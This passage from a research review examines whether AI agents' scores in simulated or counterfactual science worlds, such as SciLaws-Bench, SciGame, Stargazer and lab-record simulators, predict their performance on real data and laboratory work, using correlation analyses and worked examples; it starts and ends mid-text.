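Wan and Zhu let the tested agent describe an experiment in ordinary language. A second agent, which has the laboratory's full record and programs fitted to its data, returns the result. The laboratories support more than 100 types of action, and the tested agent can ask for settings outside the listed options. In successful runs, more than a third of the requested experiments were not in the expert solution. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averages only 45.0 out of 100.

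A fully invented world doesn't need a closed list of actions. A simulator with detailed enough laws can respond to any action those laws cover, including actions its author never thought of. The limit is unavoidable only when the response has to match reality. Wan and Zhu extend each laboratory's record only to nearby settings. To test this, they hid some recorded conditions in three tasks and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between the remaining records and 2.47% for conditions outside them. If neither the record nor the literature constrains a quantity, the twin returns a message that the agent has reached a limit of the simulation. A real laboratory has no such limit, and an unusual experiment there might produce the project's most interesting result.

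### Carrying out the experiment and measuring the result

In Ji and colleagues' simulated ecosystem, a population that the agent holds fixed stays exactly at the chosen value, and random noise affects only the readings. Real experiments can also go wrong before anyone takes a reading. A simulator could include such failures by adding execution errors drawn from laboratory logs. If 3% of logged liquid transfers delivered the wrong volume, the simulator could spoil 3% of its transfers without notifying the agent.

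Parts of such a system already exist. In Wan and Zhu's simulator, readings from separate samples vary as much as the laboratory's repeated measurements did, and an agent that uses up a scarce material cannot get it back. Their simulator leaves out physical operation, but according to *ChemWorld* (2026), two others, LabUtopia and Labimus, cover the handling of objects and instruments. Written instructions can also be faulty. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs defects in a written protocol before turning it into standard actions for laboratory devices. People still carry out the operations that the devices do not support.

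However, a log contains only the errors that someone noticed, and it describes only the staff who kept it. If a procedure has 20 transfers that must all go right, and trained staff get 3% of transfers wrong, the procedure works 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. If novices get 10% wrong, it works for them only 12% of the time. A simulator based on a trained team's logs would therefore greatly overstate a novice's chances, and novices are a major concern in assessments of weapons risk. An author could guess a novice's error rate but would have to observe real novices to confirm it. Leaving out recorded errors is therefore a contingent omission, while leaving out hand skill and unnoticed errors is a structural one.

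Unrealistic measurement is easier to fix. Besides random noise, a simulator can include drifting instruments, mislabeled samples and misleading coincidences. Some tasks in *TwinLab-Bench* already include such coincidences. For example, all the samples measured on one date may also come from one batch, so an apparent difference between dates could be a difference between batches.

### Judging results and finding faults

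An invented world can test scepticism by giving the agent something that isn't worth explaining. In LongChang's scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash gave a ball equal pushes and concluded that a grey tile had low friction, because the ball travelled farther there. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the extra distance. Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in worlds where some signals carry only noise or a copy of another signal. In those worlds, 115 of 127 final programs tried to predict at least one of these signals.

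Troubleshooting is harder to include because the task writer needs a believable fault. Wan and Zhu take faults from laboratory records. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause. It never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount. The model's most common serious error was accepting an explanation without a test that could rule out the alternatives. This error was responsible for seven of the 16 runs that scored zero on tasks with experiments.

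A designer could put the same fault into an invented world because somebody had already found it. If the laboratory never explained a fault, the designer could invent a cause and still create a good puzzle, but solving it would be weak evidence that the agent could find the real cause.

### Deciding when to stop

Ji and colleagues knew the true law when they set each budget, so an agent that keeps looking is always right to assume that the answer can be found within budget. Real researchers have no such assurance and often have to decide whether to abandon a line of work.

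The builder's reply is to include questions without a reachable answer. Wan and Zhu have done this: in some of their tasks, the correct conclusion is that the available budget cannot settle the question. The guarantee of an affordable answer is therefore contingent, but it is less clear how many unanswerable questions there should be. Let q be the share of questions that an agent could answer within its budget, and let h be its chance of solving one of these in the first half of the budget. If it has found nothing by then, the probability that the question is answerable is

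q(1 − h) / (1 − qh).

Suppose an agent has searched long enough to have a 60% chance (h) of finding the answer if there is one, and has found nothing. The probability that the question is answerable is then 100% if every question in the field is answerable, 29% if half are, and 4% if a tenth are. The best time to give up therefore depends heavily on this share (q), which in a real field is a fact about that field. An author can choose a value of q for an invented world, but an agent that gives up at sensible times there may stop far too early or too late in a field where q is different.

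The guarantee that the agent can express the answer is also partly structural. An author can make a law too complicated for the agent's language, but the simulator needs a complete written law to run, so it cannot include a phenomenon that nobody knows how to write down.

Agents already have trouble deciding when to stop. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover scientific findings, lists both premature endings and endless loops among its types of error. In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra used about 40 turns whether its limit was 100 or 500, and it sometimes left questions open. More persistence doesn't always help. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 spent at least 90% of its budget in eight of its 21 failed runs, and doubling the budget for those eight led to only two passes.

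### How much the missing stages matter

Surveys suggest that AI helps with some stages of research more than others, which may make the gaps in invented worlds matter more. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and said that the main obstacles were shifting towards physical experiments and validation.

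*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A "later stage" also doesn't always mean laboratory work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of respondents, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. About half said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

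Records of actual use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of how researchers divide their time, so AI use can be compared with the work itself.

| Activity | Share of Claude sessions | Share of researchers' time | Sessions relative to time |
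|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 27.6% | 1.2 |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 7.1% | 0.6 |
| Gathering data | 11.5% | 28.6% | 0.4 |

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. The scientists often asked for suggestions when exploring a new direction, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

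Low use of AI for a task does not prove that AI is bad at it. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to form their own ideas, and that some idea generation may be in sessions classified as something else. All three companies sell the systems they studied. Still, the low figure for gathering data makes sense because much of that work is physical.

Invented worlds leave out most of this slow work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes very little time or money, with biomedical science, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Experiments in an invented world have a price, but the simulator returns results immediately, so in this respect the world is closer to program search.

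Anthropic's time estimates give a rough idea of what that leaves out. If AI did everything except data gathering instantly, the work would be only about 3.5 times faster overall (1/0.286), because data gathering takes an estimated 28.6% of the time. AI could also speed up data gathering that happens on a computer, so the true limit may be higher, but it could be much lower in fields that depend on long laboratory experiments.

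## Do scores in invented worlds track results on real scientific data?

The most direct test is to give a model the same problem twice, once with real data and once in a simulator with an altered law, and see whether it does well on both. Huang and colleagues did this in September 2026 with fourteen language models and SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research. The problems cover six disciplines, including ecology and hydrology, materials and engineering, and the social sciences. None of them is hazardous science, so SciLaws-Bench can test whether performance in simulated worlds tracks performance on real data, but not whether either predicts ability in weapons work.

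### How the two versions work

In the real version, the agent receives a fixed data set and writes a formula to fit it. The researchers then test the formula on held-back data, often from conditions the agent never saw, such as later years or different materials. A few of the data sets come from scientific simulations rather than physical measurements, so "real" here means data that scientists use in their research.

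In the simulated version, the agent starts with no data and chooses its own measurements. Language models propose changes to a published formula, and a judge picks one to create the hidden law. For example, one hidden law adds a term for the energy that rock absorbs as earthquake waves travel to a published formula for how strongly the ground shakes. These counterfactual laws keep the real variable names and scientific background, so each simulated problem is much closer to its real counterpart than an ecosystem of unnamed populations would be. If scores on these problems don't predict results on real data, scores from worlds that resemble real science less are unlikely to do so.

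Each formula for real data gets two scores. The first, numeric fit, compares its error with that of the best published formula:

S_N = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula / error of the best published formula)

Scores below 0 count as 0. A formula that matches the best published one scores 0.5, one that halves the error scores 0.75, and one with twice the error or more scores 0. Some problems use R², the share of variation a formula explains, and the equivalent score is

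S_N = 0.5 + ½ × (R² of the submitted formula − R² of the best published formula) / (1 − R² of the best published formula).

The second score, scientific validity, measures whether the formula behaves as a sensible law in that field should:

S_V = a × M/N

N is the number of requirements the researchers took from the literature, such as a quantity never becoming negative, and M is the number the formula meets. The factor a is normally 1 but drops to 0 if the formula hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants.

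Formulas for the simulated version get a structure score, S_S. A formula gets 0.25 for the right variables or trend, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for the published formula plus most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete hidden law. Anything less gets 0. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned the validity and structure scores. On a sample of its decisions, it agreed with five human experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

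This table gives the average scores, in percent, of seven of the fourteen models.

| Model | Fit on real data (S_N) | Validity on real data (S_V) | Hidden-law recovery (S_S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
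| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

### Two correlations that seem to disagree

Models that recover more of the hidden laws also tend to fit real data better. Across the fourteen models, the average fit and the average structure score have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. But when Huang and colleagues compared GPT-6's two scores problem by problem, the correlation was 0.06, so whether GPT-6 recovered the hidden law in a problem barely predicted how well it fitted the real data for that problem.

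An invented example shows how both results can be true. Each cell gives a model's score on the simulated version of a problem, then its score on the real version.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 / 40 | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 |
| Middling | 60 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Strong | 80 / 80 | 80 / 60 | 60 / 80 | 60 / 60 | 70 / 70 |

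The averages match, so the correlation across models is 1, but within each model the correlation across problems is 0. The strong model scores 80 on the simulated versions of A and B and 60 on those of C and D, yet in each pair its real scores are 80 on one problem and 60 on the other. Someone could use the simulated averages to choose between models, but the strong model's simulated scores don't help predict which real problems it can handle.

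The correlation across models is the relevant one when a safety evaluator wants to judge whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor. If the evaluator wants to judge a model's ability in one particular kind of work, the correlation across problems matters more, because an overall average can hide a weakness or a strength there.

Fourteen models are too few to pin down the first correlation. The usual way to calculate an interval converts the correlation r to

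z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.83 and n = 14, z is 1.19 and the standard error is 0.30. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.94. Even this is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent and six of them come from OpenAI. The same method gives −0.12 to 0.24 for the correlation across GPT-6's 118 problems. The two intervals don't overlap, so the contrast is unlikely to be an accident of small numbers.

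Chance could explain part of the low correlation, because GPT-6 attempted each version of a problem only once. Luck mostly cancels out in an average over 118 problems, but not in a comparison of individual problems. If luck accounted for half of the variation in each score, an observed correlation of 0.06 would correspond to a true one of about 0.12, and the top of the interval, 0.24, would correspond to 0.48. The relationship could therefore be moderate, but the best estimate is still that it is weak.

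A formula's familiarity may also push the two scores in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues compared the 11 problems whose best published formula every model could produce from memory with the 46 where no model could. Models recovered at least the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time on the familiar problems and 61% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. On real data, however, they clearly beat the published formula on 36% of the unfamiliar problems but only 12% of the familiar ones, where they more often just matched it. GPT-6 also did better on the unfamiliar problems, beating the formula on 59% of them and on 36% of the familiar ones. A famous formula is easy to recall and may be hard to improve on, so it can raise the structure score without raising the fit score. If so, part of the low correlation comes from the scoring methods rather than a lack of shared skill.

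### How much general quality explains

The correlation of 0.83 is weaker evidence for invented worlds than it appears, because some models are better than others at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in a similar order. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, still correlated at 0.68. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks taken by 96 model configurations, with every pair positively correlated. The comparable rank correlation in SciLaws-Bench, between fit and hidden-law recovery, is only slightly higher, at 0.85.

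Suppose that general quality is the only thing two tests have in common. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with general quality:

r(A, B) = r(A, general) × r(B, general)

Epoch AI combines its benchmarks into a single index of capability, and the median benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with that index. Two such benchmarks would correlate with each other at about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 if they had only general capability in common. This estimate is rough, partly because each benchmark contributes to the index, but it shows that general capability alone could produce a correlation close to 0.83.

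Including models of very different ages makes the problem worse. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations, because newer models tend to beat older ones on any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the benchmarks. SciLaws-Bench includes one old model, GPT-4o-mini, which is the only one of the fourteen without a reasoning mode. It comes last on all three scores, but removing it barely changes the correlation between fit and hidden-law recovery, which stays at 0.83.

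General quality does not fully explain scores on other tests, which leaves room for a test to detect something more specific. Zhu tried to predict scores on one benchmark from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. Three factors predicted better with the methods that worked best, but the advantage was modest and disappeared with some other methods. A similar analysis could show whether hidden-law recovery predicts success on real data after accounting for general quality, but with only fourteen models the answer would be very uncertain.

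A model's general quality in SciLaws-Bench appears to depend partly on how well it chooses among its own ideas. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that agents tried before submitting an answer in 66 of the real problems. Several models tried similarly good formulas, but the weaker models more often submitted one that was worse than their best. GPT-5.4-mini lost an average of 0.14 in fit this way, while GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.03 to 0.04. Choosing poorly would probably lower a model's score on any problem, from a real or invented world, that requires a single answer.

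A model's score can also understate what a person could get from the model. When GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts at each real problem instead of five, the best fit among them rose by 4.5 points, but the fit the model chose improved by less than two. A user with a good way to test the candidates could capture more of that gain.

### Progress on hidden laws and on real data

If skill in simulated worlds carried over closely to real data, a large improvement in simulated worlds should come with a visible improvement on real data. Comparing GPT-6 with GPT-5.5 is a good test, because GPT-6 recovers hidden laws much better. Huang and colleagues estimated the differences between the two models by repeatedly resampling the 118 problems.

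| Score | GPT-6 minus GPT-5.5, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-law recovery | 14.2 | 8.9 to 19.7 |
| Fit on real data | 1.2 | −1.5 to 4.0 |
| Validity on real data | 1.1 | −2.9 to 4.9 |

Only the improvement in hidden-law recovery is clearly different from zero. Claude Opus 5.5 similarly improves on Claude Opus 4.8 by 8.7 points in hidden-law recovery and 0.5 in validity. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between repeated attempts.

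The small gain in fit may be partly due to random noise in the real measurements, which no formula can predict. If noise made up 80% of the best published formula's error, even the true law would score only 1 − ½ × 0.8 = 0.6, so a model that had already reached 0.5 would have little room to improve. Noise cannot explain why the validity score hardly moved, because it does not limit that score and GPT-6 still fails about a sixth of the requirements.

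Validity is also the closer counterpart to hidden-law recovery, because both concern the form of a law and not just its predictions. Across the averages for all fourteen models, the two have a correlation of 0.73. The correlation falls to 0.60 without GPT-4o-mini, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.86, and to 0.50 without GPT-6 as well. Much of the apparent relationship therefore depends on two unusual models, and what remains is compatible with anything from almost no link to a strong one. The same judge assigned both scores, which could inflate the correlation.

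A model can do well on real data by one measure, fit or validity, and badly by the other. Huang and colleagues took pairs of formulas submitted for the same problem and checked whether the one with the better fit was also more valid. It was in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting ties as half, which is barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When the difference in fit was large, at 0.4 or more, the figure rose to 66.4%. In a problem about how gold absorbs neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max's formula had the best fit of any model's, at 0.73, but it contained a peak that does not exist in the data and scored 0 for validity. So a simulated test that predicted one of these measures on real data might not predict the other.

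### Two problems with opposite results

GPT-5.5's work on two problems shows what the weak relationship looks like in practice. The first is the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958. In the simulated version, carbon dioxide (c) follows an exponential law,

c = A + B·exp(k(t − T₀)),

where t is the year and the other letters are constants. GPT-5.5 made seven rounds of measurements and fitted exactly this kind of curve. It then submitted a quadratic instead:

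c = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x², where x = t − 2000.

In the simulated version, the submitted formula tracked the data because a slow exponential and a quadratic look much alike over a few decades, but it had the wrong form and scored 0.25. On the real record, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with three seasonal terms. That formula scored 0.78 for fit and beat a published reference with 12 constants. A flexible curve was enough to predict the real data but earned little credit in the simulated version.

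The results are reversed in a problem about how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths. GPT-5.5 gathered 158 simulated measurements across 14 crystals, compared several families of formula and recovered the hidden law exactly:

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

In this formula, n is the refractive index, which measures how much the crystal slows light, λ is the wavelength, and the other letters are constants that differ between crystals. On the real data, GPT-5.5 chose another type of formula, a series in powers of the wavelength, and scored only 0.21. The best published formula was also a series of this type, with four terms, so the simplicity of the formula does not explain the low score. The model evidently found a suitable law for crystals in one setting but not in the other.

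In both cases, the difference between the versions seems to come from what counted as success and what the agent could measure, not from how well the model knew the subject. So it is important to know how closely the two versions match.

### The objection that the two versions are different tests

The two versions of SciLaws-Bench use substantially different procedures for gathering data and for scoring. Zhao and colleagues, who created *SciGame*, conclude from these differences that predictive accuracy in one version is not directly comparable with accuracy in the other.

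| Feature | Real version | Simulated version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A fixed set, available from the start | None at first; the agent can make up to ten rounds of measurements |
| Noise | Whatever the data contain | Based on the real data, but reduced if it is too large |
| Correct law | Unknown | Known to the researchers |
| Agent's instructions | Predict new data accurately | Recover the structure of the law |
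| Main score | Error compared with the best published formula | Similarity to the hidden law |

The treatment of noise makes the simulator easier than the real data in two ways. Huang and colleagues fit the hidden law to the real data, then remove any systematic pattern from the remaining errors. They also shrink the random scatter where necessary, so that its variance is at most about a ninth of the variance due to the law. In real data, a systematic pattern in the errors may be what a better law has to explain, but the simulator has no such pattern because the hidden law accounts for everything except random scatter.

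The freedom to choose measurements matters too. In one real problem, about the internal structure of the proton, the agent had 37 measurements at input values of up to 1.83, but the test covered values from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini found several formulas that fitted the 37 measurements about equally well, but at the far end of the test range their predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. Eight of the fourteen models scored 0 for fit. In a simulator covering the whole range, an agent could take measurements at the higher values and discard the formulas that didn't fit them.

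The real-data and simulator scores measure different things, so GPT-6's averages of 51 on real data and 72 in the simulator don't show that simulated problems are easier for it. Correlations are less affected because they don't require the same scale. SciLaws-Bench therefore still provides evidence that a score from this simulator does little to predict which real problems GPT-6 will handle well. An evaluator who used a simulated test as a proxy for real research would face the same differences between the two measures.

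The objection does weaken any explanation of the result. The correlation of 0.06 might mean that skill in simulated worlds fails to transfer to real data. It might also mean that choosing measurements is a different skill from analysing a fixed data set, or that recovering a law is a different skill from making predictions. SciLaws-Bench changes all of these things at once, so it can't show which one matters. SciGame keeps the procedure constant but has no real data, so it can't show this either.

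### A comparison with one procedure

*Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated and real data, using the same tools and pass criteria for both. The agents look for planets around other stars. A planet's gravity makes its star wobble, which causes small changes in the star's measured speed. The agent has to use these changes to work out how many planets there are and describe their orbits. Of the 120 tasks, 100 use simulated planetary systems and 20 use published observations. All the tasks follow the real laws of motion, so the paper compares simulated and real data but doesn't test made-up laws.

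To pass, an agent must fit the data well, find the right number of planets and describe their effects accurately. Liu and colleagues ran eight models three times each.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Range of pass rates across models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, easy | 20 | 13.3% to 80.0% |
| Simulated, medium | 40 | 17.9% to 35.0% |
| Simulated, hard | 40 | 0% to 5.8% |
| Real | 20 | 0% for every model |

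Every model scored zero on the real tasks, so a correlation with the simulated scores can't be calculated. The easy simulated tasks did separate the models clearly, with one passing 80% of them and another 13%. If the real tasks had been only as hard as the hard simulated ones, the models would have succeeded in about 12 of their 480 attempts. The real data therefore seem harder for these models than anything the simulator produced.

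Every solution the agents submitted for real data explained the observations better than a flat line, and 40% had acceptably small errors. But only 27% had the right number of planets, and none passed the test for describing the planets correctly. In the closest cases, the agents found the correct orbital periods but overestimated the size of the star's wobble. Published research had already solved all 20 systems, and Liu and colleagues recovered the published orbits from the same data with standard software, so the data were sufficient to find the correct answers.

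The result is limited evidence about current models because Liu and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6, such as GPT-5.3-codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model might pass some of the real tasks, which would allow a proper comparison. The sample is also narrow, with only twenty tasks from one area of astronomy. Still, scores on simulated and real data differed even when the procedure was the same, so differences in procedure are probably not the only reason the results diverge.

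### From separate questions to whole projects

A formula is only one part of a research project, and a model that is good at the parts may not be good at the whole. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, using a test called the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. Experts chose research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, broke them down into 43 kinds of task, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about those tasks. For eight of the projects, the researchers also had models work on the project itself. A model suggested candidates, a computer program evaluated them, and the model used the results to suggest better ones.

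Scores on the questions only partly predicted success in the projects. Models that did well on questions about gene editing or the properties of molecules also did well on the related projects. Most models did poorly both on questions about quantum and condensed-matter physics and on a project from that field. But models did better on one chemistry project than their question scores would predict, and worse on another.

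In the first, the models had to search 1.37 million metal compounds for those whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. No model was good at answering questions about the properties of such compounds, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best compound within 100 suggestions. Song and colleagues infer that a sense of which direction to search can make up for gaps in knowledge. It probably also helped that the program evaluated every suggestion, so the model could recover from a wrong guess.

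In the second project, the models had to plan complete routes for making a molecule. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions about such planning correctly, but none of the language models outperformed conventional planning software in the project. A likely reason is that errors compound, since a route fails if any step is invalid. GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, did best among the language models.

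No model came first in all eight projects, which is further evidence that a single average is a poor guide to which kinds of work a model can do. But the study is small. It covers only a few models from 2025 and one search method, and its results came from computer programs instead of laboratory experiments. Eight projects are also too few to estimate precisely how question scores relate to project results.

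Newer models are still far from reliable on whole investigations. On the tasks that Wan and Zhu built from real laboratory records, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 40.2 out of 100, second to Claude Fable 5.2. The other models average between 5.4 and 31.7. Claude Opus 5.5 passed none of the tasks when it had no budget for experiments, so knowledge and analysis alone were not enough.

None of this is hazardous science, and the Scientific Discovery Evaluation gives a reason for caution about extending the results to dangerous work. Experts derived its questions from the same projects that the models later attempted, yet scores on those questions only partly predicted the project results. An invented world has much less in common with hazardous work than those questions had with their projects.

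## What is lost when prior knowledge is taken away?

A test designer can prevent recall by making the agent's knowledge either useless or misleading. In an ecosystem of unnamed populations, for example, facts about real animals don't help. With an altered law of gravity, the agent's knowledge leads to a specific wrong answer, so the agent has to give up the old law as well as find the new one.

Good scientists are slow to give up well-tested laws. Suppose a chemist's measurement contradicts one. Let q be the chance, before the measurement, that the law fails in this situation, and let e be the chance that a faulty measurement would produce the same contradiction. If a failed law always produces it, the probability that the law is wrong is now

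q / (q + (1 − q)e).

If q is 1 in 10,000 and e is 1 in 50, the probability that the law is wrong is about 0.5%, and the chemist should check the equipment. In a test whose designer altered half of the laws, q is 0.5, and the same measurement makes it 98% likely that the law is wrong. An agent with the chemist's habits would be too slow to abandon familiar laws in the test, so its score would understate what it could do in a laboratory.

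This defence no longer holds if three independent measurements all contradict the law, because the probability that the law is wrong then rises to 93% even for the chemist. An agent that still holds on to the law is making a mistake that would also matter in real research.

### Where the method came from

In the early study *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered eleven kinds of task, including arithmetic, chess and programming. The altered arithmetic included addition in base 9, where 35 + 47 makes 83 instead of 82. They checked that a model had understood the change by asking it an easier question, such as which number comes next when counting in base 9.

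The models did much worse on the altered tasks. On most tasks, though, models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the altered one, which suggests that they had not simply memorized answers and that some of their skill carried over. Familiarity still helped within the altered tasks. Models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing.

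Wu and colleagues also warn that an altered task may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, a musician asked to name the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. They tested models from 2023, but the newest tests have the same problem.

### Famous laws and new ones

SciGame, Zhao and colleagues' set of paired original and altered worlds, has 44 families of tasks. Twenty use famous laws, such as the pendulum law. The other 24 use relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Depending on the condition, the agent has no measurements, a fixed set of measurements, or measurements it chooses itself.

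The table shows how often nine models found the exact formula from four fixed measurements, with no candidate formulas to choose from. The averages in the SciGame paper's text are somewhat higher than those calculated from its model-by-model results, so both appear here.

| Laws | Version | Average in the text | Average of the nine models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 58.6% | 52.4% |
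| Famous | Altered | 0% | 0% |
| Newly published | Original | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| Newly published | Altered | 8.9% | 8.6% |

The models' success falls to zero when Zhao and colleagues alter a famous law, but only by about half when they alter a new one, which the models cannot have memorized. The researchers suggest that prior knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered laws. That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison cannot establish it because the researchers altered the famous and new laws in different ways.

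For each famous law, they list three changes. A real pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass of the bob. The changes make the period depend on mass, add an extra power of 1.2 and add an interaction between length and mass. The new relations usually get one change, and occasionally two of the same kind. For example, one paper gives the temperature at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its crystal structure as

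T = 533 + 2.4P,

where P is the pressure. The altered version replaces P with a curved function of P that has the same values at both ends of the range. Halfway along, the temperature is about 672 instead of 725. Finding one curve is surely easier than finding three separate changes from four measurements, whatever the agent remembers. A fair comparison would apply the same kind of change to both collections.

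Memory also widens the gap by helping the models with the original laws. With no measurements, they wrote the exact famous law in 13% to 37% of attempts, depending on the model, and never wrote the exact form of a new relation. The average for famous laws was 30%, so the models could have achieved more than half of the success in the table without any data. Taking that help away would lower the score even if memory never misled the models.

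### Accepting the evidence without finding the formula

A better way to look for conflict with memory is to make the formula easy to find. In another version of SciGame, the agent receives the original law g and the altered law g′, combined as

G = (1 − s)g + s·g′,

and only has to work out whether s is 0 or 1. One measurement is enough wherever the two laws give different values. This table covers the famous laws, and the first three columns of results count attempts whose predictions were accurate to within a set tolerance.

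| Model | Original law, both formulas supplied | Altered law, both formulas supplied | Altered law, no formulas supplied | Exact altered formula found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 28.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 0% |

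The models had four fixed measurements when they received the formulas, and chose their own measurements when they did not.

The bottom three models do much worse on the altered law than on the original, even when given the correct formula. They may be falling back on the familiar law. Weak arithmetic could have the same effect, because a model that gives up on the calculation and guesses the familiar law will be right whenever the law is the original. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 don't have this problem. When they choose their own experiments, they usually predict the altered world accurately, so they are clearly not relying on the old law, but they cannot write the new law in its exact form. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow a curve closely without having the right structure.

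The zero in the first table is therefore poor evidence that the strongest models favor remembered laws over the data. It mostly reflects the requirement to give the exact formula, which many practical uses don't need. For weaker models, conflict with memory remains a plausible cause of failure. They have less reason than the chemist to trust memory over the measurements, since they are told that the world may differ from familiar laws and the measurements contain no random noise.

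### Slipping back into real physics

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) examined written answers to see how models fall back on what they know, which lists of formulas and scores do not show. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of events in three worlds, then had to propose rules, restate them precisely, use them to make predictions and review their own work. Each model made five attempts at each world.

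In one invented world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Six of the 15 attempts passed. Gemini reintroduced the real law in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time but failed three attempts because its lists of rules were redundant or poorly organized.

Six of 15 attempts also passed in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, where heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. This theory appears often in the models' training data, nearly always as an example of a mistake. Some attempts failed because the strict marking rules prohibited modern terms and ideas, even when the model mentioned them only to reject them. In one failed attempt, Claude wrote that it would not assume a feather falls like an iron ball, which Zhang counted as a leak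 of modern physics.

No attempt passed in the third invented world, where every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. The models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size. Most often, they assumed that energy was the quantity that shrinks. Under the rule, a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres has a swing of 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 centimetres, after 100 seconds. If its energy shrank by 1% a second instead, the swing would be about 6 centimetres, because the swing is proportional to the square root of the energy.

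Reasoning from energy works well in real physics, so this error is weak evidence against a model's ability in a real laboratory. The self-reviews are more worrying. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a substantive error, the model reported that it had made none, and missing errors that often would be a serious problem in real research too. However, the study is small, and two language models did most of the marking. They disagreed so often that a human had to settle disputed cases in all three worlds.

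### Finding and weighing papers

Both ways of removing recall also remove the scientific literature, so an agent in an invented world never has to find out what other people have measured, decide whom to believe, or explain why two papers disagree.

Suppose one paper reports that an industrial enzyme processes 10 units a minute, with a standard error of 1, and another reports 16, with a standard error of 2. The usual way to combine them gives each result a weight of one over its squared error:

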